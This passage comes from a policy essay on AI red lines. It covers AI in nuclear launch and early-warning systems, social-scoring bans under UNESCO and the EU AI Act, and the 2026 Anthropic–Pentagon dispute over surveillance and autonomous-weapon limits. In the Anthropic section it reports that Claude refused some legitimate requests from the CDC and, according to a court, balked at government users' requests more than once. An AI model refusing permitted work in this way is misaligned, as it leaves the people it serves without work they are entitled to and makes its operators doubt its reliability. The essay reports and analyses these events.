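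The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) sets out the reasons governments gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. Pakistan complained that the text left out other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons, and overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run their command systems and what they disclose about them.

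The drafters had tried to build on what these governments already accepted. In the preamble they quoted the 2024 sentence from the United States and China, and the British and French policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". They quoted nothing comparable from Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against the text even though it cited their own positions with approval, and China declined to support it.

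At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, and warned of the risks of putting AI into command and early warning systems. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). They reject the treaty as a whole, so their absence is weak evidence of their views on AI.

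### If no revenue is at stake, why resist?

Lost revenue cannot explain the UN vote, because no company would lose sales from a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons. Contractors do sell software for early warning and military planning, but the resolution would have allowed it under human oversight. Any resistance must therefore come from fear of losing some military advantage or dislike of being bound.

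When the Western powers say that the resolution neglects AI's benefits, they are protecting an advantage they hope to gain. Russia's complaint is about who gets to discuss the matter. The United States has also objected to international rules on military AI more generally. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it voted against a companion resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting a similar one in 2024, because it saw a step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

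No revenue was at stake in either the Lima statement or the UN vote, so revenue can't explain why the United States and China accepted the statement but declined to support the resolution. The statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covered the whole command system, and that breadth may have made the difference. The setting may also have mattered, since the two nuclear powers chose their own words in Lima, whereas at the UN a majority without nuclear weapons made demands of them. Because the resolution differed from the statement in both respects, it is unclear from the vote which mattered more. A text written by the nuclear states and limited to launch decisions would be a better test.

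The economic argument still helps explain the Shenzhen understanding. The United States and China could agree in the middle of a trade and technology dispute partly because neither had to slow its companies down. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" over AI, and in the same interview he defended tighter limits on China's access to American chips.

The main military argument against a ban on delegating launch decisions is that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to guard against this. By most accounts, if commanders switched it on in a crisis and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. Its designers reportedly considered and rejected a version without the crew. North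 Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this could mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine.

States with missile submarines at sea have less need to automate launch decisions, because the submarines should survive a surprise attack and their crews can wait for orders. A mistaken launch would probably lead to the state's own destruction. Keeping humans in charge of launches is therefore in the larger powers' interest whatever their rivals do, and a treaty limited to that would require little of them that they wouldn't do anyway. A state with a small arsenal and leaders who expect to be the first target would be more tempted to automate.

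### What happens before the decision

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. In that time, satellites and radars must detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and staff must brief the president on the options. The president may then have only a few minutes to choose. A ban on AI launch decisions applies to that choice and leaves militaries free to automate all the earlier steps.

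In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted this in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He warns that faster processing may leave people too little time to oversee key decisions and the plans behind them, and that some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, choose among military options. Baptista and Chen note that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs of deeper AI integration in both the United States and China, even though the two countries agree on human control of nuclear use.

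AI could improve early warning by combining data from more sensors and spotting patterns that people miss. The Western powers presumably had such benefits in mind when they opposed the resolution. But developers have almost no real examples of nuclear attacks to train these systems on. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations, and that an enemy who tampered with its training data could teach it to ignore certain threats. They also worry that operators under pressure will rely too heavily on an AI's recommendation because it seems more objective than a colleague's opinion.

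Overreliance on a warning system is dangerous because most of its alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm is about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. Yet the officer on duty may never have seen the system make a mistake, and will be inclined to believe it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles and correctly judged it false, partly because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more. An officer may find it harder to disagree with a confident assessment from software that has already taken such points into account.

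If a president orders a strike because an AI system wrongly reported an attack, nobody has broken the ban, since a human made the decision.

### What human control means

Governments use similar words for quite different commitments:

| Who and when | What humans must control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Everything that leads up to the decision |
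| Britain and France, standing policy | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Which actions are critical |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | How much oversight is enough |
| United States and China, 2026, according to Bessent | The launch of any major military operation | What counts as major, and what the human has to do |

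On the least demanding reading, human control means that a person gives the final order. A president who approves the only option on the screen thirty seconds before a deadline would meet that standard. A more demanding reading requires that the person could realistically refuse. That takes time, some evidence that did not pass through the same software, and enough training to know when the software tends to fail. The British and French wording goes some way towards this, because advising a leader is part of "informing" the decision. But a government can still decide for itself that a piece of software is useful but not critical.

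Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" because, without one, they could use the same phrase to justify very different amounts of automation. Mennesson and Harjani add that states have not settled what counts as oversight, or how to hold anyone accountable for systems they keep secret.

Vagueness can also be useful. Sullivan could present the 2024 sentence as a first step because neither side had to change anything to agree to it. A definition that required ten minutes for deliberation, or a second source of warning that doesn't use AI, would achieve more, but it would be harder to agree on because both militaries would have to examine their procedures and perhaps give up tools they value.

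### Why outsiders can hardly check

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see from outside whether a command computer waits for a person's approval. A state could also show them the approval step and remove it after they left. A proper inspection would have to cover the software, the communications and the orders given to officers. No nuclear state is likely to allow this, because a rival who understood its command system would know how to disable it. The General Assembly asked only for voluntary information "without prejudice to national security", and the nuclear states would not support even that.

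Weak verification may not matter much for a ban limited to launch decisions, because states have their own reasons to obey it. A state that secretly automated its launches would take a huge risk for a small gain. Verification matters more for rules on AI used for warning and advice, because militaries expect real benefits from these uses and would suspect their rivals of breaking the rules to get them.

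Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about such rules in a paper from November 2026. It accepts that AI changes quickly, but argues that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years because armed forces are slow to adopt the technology. Because much military AI has commercial origins, governments could also refer to testing standards that are already partly public, without opening classified programmes. Common standards would help a government that wanted to use AI carefully, but its rivals could not tell from the standards whether it was doing so.

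### What a launch ban would prevent

For now, a ban on AI launch decisions would prevent very little. Perry World House observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not made formal commitments. The ban would mostly guard against governments changing their minds later, for instance if faster missiles or better submarine tracking made leaders doubt that they could retaliate in time. This protection is worth having because the ban would cost almost nothing and such a change of mind could lead to nuclear war. The ban would be worth more if it included Russia and the smaller nuclear powers, some of which have stronger reasons to automate than the United States or China.

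Cooperation on AI may also be one of the few openings left in nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Perry World House thinks concern about AI could bring governments back to talks on nuclear risk. The Shenzhen summit offers only mild support for this, since the leaders promised such talks without mentioning AI or setting a date.

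The more likely dangers are a false warning that people believe, a recommendation they have no time to question, and a cyberattack that hits command systems without anyone having ordered it. Sisson's proposal directly addresses the cyberattack danger. It would require more of both countries than the 2024 sentence did, because each might want fast, automated cyber weapons in a war. Reducing the other two dangers would mean limiting how militaries use AI for early warning and advice. The Western nuclear powers defended the benefits of AI in these systems when they voted against the UN resolution.

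## Banning social scoring

Social scoring means rating people by their conduct or character and treating them better or worse because of the rating. Companies do similar things for profit. Banks score borrowers, insurers score drivers, and online shops track customers who return too many parcels. A carelessly drafted ban on social scoring could therefore cost banks and insurers a lot, whereas nobody would lose sales under a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The cost depends mainly on how the drafters separate the scoring they object to from the scoring that businesses rely on.

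### UNESCO's recommendation

The widest agreement on social scoring comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The agreement is a single line, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces the line to Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, who in 2019 urged governments to prohibit AI systems that fail to comply with human rights law.

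States apply UNESCO's recommendation voluntarily. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) points out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance it condemns. The United States was not a member at the time, as it left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023. The recommendation's line on social scoring does not define the term. When UNESCO presented the text, its spokeswoman called such technologies invasive but named no country or company that used them, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. UNESCO (2021) also reassured governments in the preamble that dealing with ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development".

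A government could agree to all of this without changing what it does. The agreement of every UNESCO member is therefore weak evidence that states will give up scoring their citizens.

### What the European Union prohibits

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act is much more demanding. It has bound companies and public bodies throughout the EU since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the article, which go through the definition in detail. A practice must meet three conditions before the ban applies.

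The first is that somebody sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, so the ban covers both the developer of a scoring system and the customer, whether public or private. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that Europe's data protection authorities warned at the time that AI social scoring could lead to discrimination and went against the EU's values. Legislators later extended the ban to private companies.

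The second condition is that the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The result can be a number, a ranking or a label. The European Commission reads "social behaviour" broadly to include volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and "personal characteristics" to include income, address and health. A single rating from one specific situation would normally not count, because the evaluation must cover a period of time.

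The third condition is that the score leads to people being treated worse, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The treatment doesn't have to cause damage, so singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough. Having an official make the final decision doesn't exempt an agency from the ban if the score plays a sufficiently important part in that decision.

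One of the Commission's examples is a town that uses AI to rate how trustworthy its residents are. The system bases its ratings on late library books, rubbish left out on the wrong day, overdue local taxes and too little volunteering. Residents with low ratings lose public benefits and face closer surveillance. The first two conditions of the ban are met because the town uses an AI system and rates individuals on behaviour collected over time. The third is also met, because taking away someone's benefits for returning a library book late is disproportionate, so the ban applies.

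Ordinary credit scoring meets most of the same conditions. A lender uses an AI system to rate individuals on years of financial behaviour and refuses loans to those with low scores. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA count as profiling under data protection law, and the Commission says such profiling may also be an evaluation under Article 5. Credit scoring is allowed only because it doesn't meet the third condition. Income, expenses and debts are relevant to whether a person can repay, and refusing a loan that the person probably can't repay is proportionate. If the lender used unrelated personal characteristics instead, the ban would apply.

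### How the drafting limits the cost to business

The Commission draws the same distinction in other industries and in government:

| Activity | Scoring that remains lawful | Scoring that the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Uses income, expenses and debts | Uses unrelated personal characteristics |
| Insurance | Raises a driver's premium in proportion to recorded speeding | Sets life insurance prices from unrelated bank data on spending |
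| Tax inspection | Uses income and assets | Also uses social habits or internet connections |
| Welfare fraud checks | Uses lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit | Uses a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media |

The ban also allows targeted advertising if it uses relevant data and does not lead to exploitative pricing. Online shops may offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, as long as everyone else can still use the standard process. User ratings of drivers and hosts usually fall outside the ban because they only combine individual people's opinions.

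The ban lets companies keep nearly all of the scoring that earns them money. Much of what they lose was already legally doubtful. EU consumer credit law, for example, forbids lenders from taking information from social networks or using sensitive data, such as health records, when they assess a borrower. The ban probably costs companies little revenue, partly because its drafters wrote it to avoid existing businesses. A ban on all scoring of people with AI would have cost far more.

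The more costly rules are in another part of the Act. The Act classes credit scoring as "high-risk", so companies may sell it but must manage its risks, check its data and provide for human oversight. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that meeting such requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent.

In July 2026 the EU adopted both a postponement of these requirements and new bans through the Digital Omnibus, and the law firm Cooley lists both changes among the law's main amendments. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts two new prohibitions in Article 5, both of which apply from 2 December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* says they cover apps that make fake nude images of people and systems that generate child sexual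 abuse material.

Under pressure to make the Act less burdensome, legislators delayed rules that applied to a lot of ordinary business and banned two more uses that few respectable companies would defend. This is some of the better evidence for the economic argument, though cost wasn't the only reason for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

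The social scoring ban still has a compliance cost, because companies must guess what words such as "unrelated" and "disproportionate" mean. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), says that every case needs its own assessment. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An insurer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, and might give up a lawful pricing model because its lawyers could not be sure that every piece of data was relevant.

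### What governments give up

Eight of the ten examples of banned scoring in the Commission's guidelines are practices of public bodies. These bodies lose a way of finding fraud, rationing help or controlling people, rather than revenue.

One of the European Commission's examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses AI to sort parents suspected of fraud into categories, partly by low income and dual nationality. Many then lose their benefits, have to repay what they received and cannot use the normal repayment arrangements. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A ban on the scoring would have removed one cause, but not the Dutch practice of demanding a whole year's allowance back over small mistakes, which caused much of the harm.

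European governments had already lost some of these powers in court. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Poland abandoned its system for sorting unemployed people into categories after the country's constitutional court ruled against it. By the time Article 5 took effect, a government's own courts would often not have allowed this kind of scoring anyway. The ban therefore takes less away from governments than it seems to, though an explicit rule should spare some victims years of litigation.

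The drafters also permitted many of the uses that governments value most. Police may score people on behaviour from several parts of their lives if the data are relevant to preventing or investigating crime and the consequences are proportionate. Officials deciding on resettlement may use records of how people behaved in a refugee camp. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the security services have little reason to object.

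### Where China's social credit system falls

Campaigners for bans on social scoring often have China in mind. The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score, though people outside the country tend to imagine that it does. The social credit system is mostly a collection of blacklists, records and company ratings that different authorities keep. The best-known blacklist is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to carry out a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list may not buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have also run points schemes. In Rongcheng, in eastern China, residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for traffic offences and gained some for volunteering.

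The Rongcheng scheme looks a lot like the Commission's example of the town that rates its residents, and the travel restrictions arguably punish debtors in a context that has little to do with their debts. But UNESCO and the EU restrict only AI systems, so their rules don't cover a court official who adds a name to a list or a local official who records points by hand. Article 5 also protects people, not companies, so most of the company ratings would fall outside it even if they used AI.

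EU law does not apply to Chinese authorities acting in China. UNESCO's text is addressed to its members, including China, but China could follow it and keep most of the social credit system. It would mainly have to avoid adding AI. That restriction could still matter, because AI could combine scattered records into the kind of general score that people wrongly believe China already has.

### Who checks, and when

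Outsiders can check compliance with this ban more easily than with a rule on nuclear command systems, because regulators already have powers over the banks and agencies concerned. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for the EU's own institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this division of enforcement as highly fragmented. In an inspection, the developer and the user must each show what data the system uses, where it came from and why the consequences for people are proportionate.

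A weakness of AI prohibitions in many countries is that an inspection can't begin until someone suspects a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Brazil, India and Japan, that have no developer of the most advanced models. Five researchers searched official texts for rules relevant to general-purpose AI on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each rule's legal force and noted when a completed search found nothing. They used an AI model to help find and classify many of the rules, and checked its work against the original texts. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

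Researchers found 382 rules in 101 documents. Only 85 of the rules (22 per cent) were in binding law, and more than half of those were in the EU and Brazil. Brazil's proposed ban on social scoring is not among them, because the bill containing it has been in the legislature since 2023. About half of the prohibitions on uses were binding, a much larger share than of those on capabilities. But because prohibitions on uses are nearly four times as common as those on capabilities, the researchers conclude that enforcement has to wait until somebody has misused a system or suffered harm.

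This conclusion is a little too strong for Article 5. The ban covers selling a scoring system as well as using it, and the European Commission says it can apply before anyone is harmed if the system is intended or able to produce the forbidden treatment. A regulator that learned of the town's plan could stop it before any resident lost a benefit.

Breaches of a social scoring ban are hard to detect. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 56 per cent specify no way to detect a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent identify an outside monitor. The EU does better than most at specifying a detection method, but none of the specialised AI regulators that the researchers found, including the EU's own AI Office, has an explicit duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition. People with low scores may not be able to report breaches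 either, since they often don't know that a score exists.

Testing AI models before release would do little about social scoring, although the researchers see such testing as the advantage of rules on capabilities. Any model that can summarise a file and assign a number could score citizens. Whether the scoring is illegal depends on where the data came from and what an agency does with the result, and testing the model cannot reveal either. Waiting for a breach is also less dangerous with social scoring than with a biological weapon, because a court can restore benefits and order compensation, even if it cannot fully repair the harm to a family.

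The mapping is limited as evidence of what states in general will accept. The researchers chose the jurisdictions for variety rather than at random, and they left out the United States, China and all rules on defence and national security, where governments would have the most to lose. They also found that prohibitions were most common where criminal or online safety law already offered a way to enforce them, which suggests that familiarity mattered as well as cost.

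### Leicht's case for working on deployment

Countries without leading AI companies might do better to regulate how people use AI, since they have little control over how developers build it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that these "middle powers" cannot steer development in the United States and China, and that safety campaigners should stop asking them to. He thinks the EU can enforce the AI Act's rules on advanced models only while they place little burden on developers, who can otherwise ask the US government to push back. He is equally sceptical of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. He suspects that most of the powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of it, and sees no way that a US government would let other countries dictate what it does.

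Leicht argues that campaigning for such rules also does harm, because it makes AI safety look like a foreign attempt to control American industry and makes campaigners less credible at home. He would rather campaigners helped middle powers prepare for AI that others will build anyway. Criminals may use it against rich but poorly defended populations. If it replaces workers, income could flow to American AI companies that the workers' governments cannot tax.

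A ban on social scoring largely avoids Leicht's objections. Its burden falls mainly on domestic agencies, banks and insurers, so a government can enforce it without asking the US government. A foreign developer can keep selling the same general-purpose model. Even a company that specialises in scoring would lose only its European customers, since the Act doesn't stop it from selling elsewhere, including to foreign security services. This makes the ban easier to keep in place, but it also means the ban protects few people outside the EU.

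According to the mapping, middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how people deploy AI. This stretches his argument. Leicht wants governments to build defences against misuse and plan for economic disruption, but he does not argue for use bans as such. A country could ban social scoring and be no better protected against AI-assisted fraud or mass unemployment.

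The ban may hinder another part of his programme. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. Tax and welfare offices are obvious places to start, but the Commission also draws most of its examples of illegal scoring from them. In the EU, an office that wants to use AI to look for fraud first has to work out which facts about a person are relevant, and accept that it will miss some fraud by ignoring the rest.

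## Limits on military surveillance and autonomous weapons

The US military had a contract with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person's approval. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from business worth far more than the contract.

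### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to a federal court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling at around the same time.

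Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded the two disputed uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on the two disputed uses. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

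Restricting AI to "lawful" uses still permits a lot. No treaty or American statute forbids autonomous weapons as such. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. American agencies also buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine this data into a profile of each of millions of people, though no team of analysts could read it all.

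Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with such abilities in mind. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Both limits were narrow, and the one on surveillance protected only Americans, whereas UNESCO's recommendation opposes AI mass surveillance of anyone.

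### Why the Pentagon refused

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer might not have time for that mid-operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, argued in court that a supplier that can withhold important technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it means no harm.

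A Pentagon spokesman also said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, limits on these uses would have restricted the military little in practice, and it objected mostly to having a company impose them.

Even so, the limits could have prohibited some uses the Pentagon did want. A program that scans every airline passenger's records to find a few suspects might count as mass surveillance. A drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts it off from its operator might count as an autonomous weapon. A military that accepts the limits has to settle these questions with its supplier, possibly during a war.

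Officials also feared that Claude would refuse an order. Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of principles, so some of its restrictions are built into the model rather than written in the contract. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. For the military version, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude. These limits were use bans, but according to its lawyers, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly train its moral judgments into a future model, which would turn the limits into behaviour bans.

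### The blacklisting and the court cases

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designations. Because he relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

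| Law | Whose interference counts as a risk | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | "An adversary" | Federal district court in Northern California | 27 August 2026: unlawful |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | "Any person" | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She also noted that Michael emailed Amodei the morning after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

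The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation because it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military supply decisions during a war. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. According to the California record, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic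 fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The difference between the two laws may explain part of the split, because an American company fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary". MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had relied on such differences before the appeals ruling, arguing that the California decision did not affect the second designation.

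On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

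Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can decline to buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs.

### What the limits cost

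The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, told the California court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk. He estimated that the whole business could lose "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

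Much of the feared loss came from customers outside the military. ArcaMax reported from a March hearing that more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and that a financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work did not involve weapons or surveillance.

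Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant and had good reason to make the harm look large. The March injunction also prevented some of that harm, and by October Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, it still warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

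Most of the multibillion-dollar cost came from the government's retaliation. If the Pentagon had just hired another company, Anthropic would have lost the agreement and perhaps some related work. But a company deciding whether to set a limit has to allow for retaliation as well as a lost contract, and the September ruling makes retaliation more likely to survive in court. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what might count as a supply-chain risk.

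The ban also hurt the government. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before he announced it. The Pentagon told staff to remove Claude from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, and defence contractors had to look for Anthropic's technology in their products and plan how to replace it. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

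### Mass surveillance as a market

Governments rarely publish what they spend on mass surveillance. The United States discloses its total intelligence budget, about $106 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, but not how much of it pays for domestic surveillance. Individual contracts can be small. In April 2025 the immigration enforcement agency agreed to pay the data analysis company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. Banning such a system would cost the supplier a modest contract, but the agency would lose the ability to do work it could not easily do by hand.

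The businesses that collect the data have more to lose. Advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence found in 2022 that the data on sale covers nearly everyone and includes details that the government could once get only by targeting a person. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision had revenue of about 92 billion yuan ($13 billion) in 2024, though its customers include shops and homeowners as well as police forces. A broad ban on mass surveillance could hurt such companies badly, but a ban on using general-purpose models to profile a whole population would cost them much less, because they could still sell cameras and data for other purposes.

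### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could bind armies directly, so suppliers would not have to confront their own governments. In 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that work without human control. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

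The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia had heavily weakened it, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose author works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. At a review conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations. A clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028.

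Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and on the last night it reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November, the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year.

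Russia and the United States have both argued for years that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons, because armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use. The United States adds that AI could save civilians by making attacks more precise. This is a serious argument, since a tired soldier may make worse decisions than well-tested software. But existing law doesn't specify how reliable the software must be, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible for its mistakes.

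Both countries also have military reasons not to rule out autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that chooses its own target can keep attacking without it. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year. Much of that was for drones and vessels that people would still supervise, so a ban on killing without human approval would rule out only some of what the money buys, though a vaguer ban could threaten far more.

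In 2018 China proposed to single out weapons with five features: they are lethal, need no human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to weapons of this kind would require states to give up very little. A ban that required more of them would be as hard to check as a ban on AI launch decisions, because whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software.

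### What one company's limit can prevent

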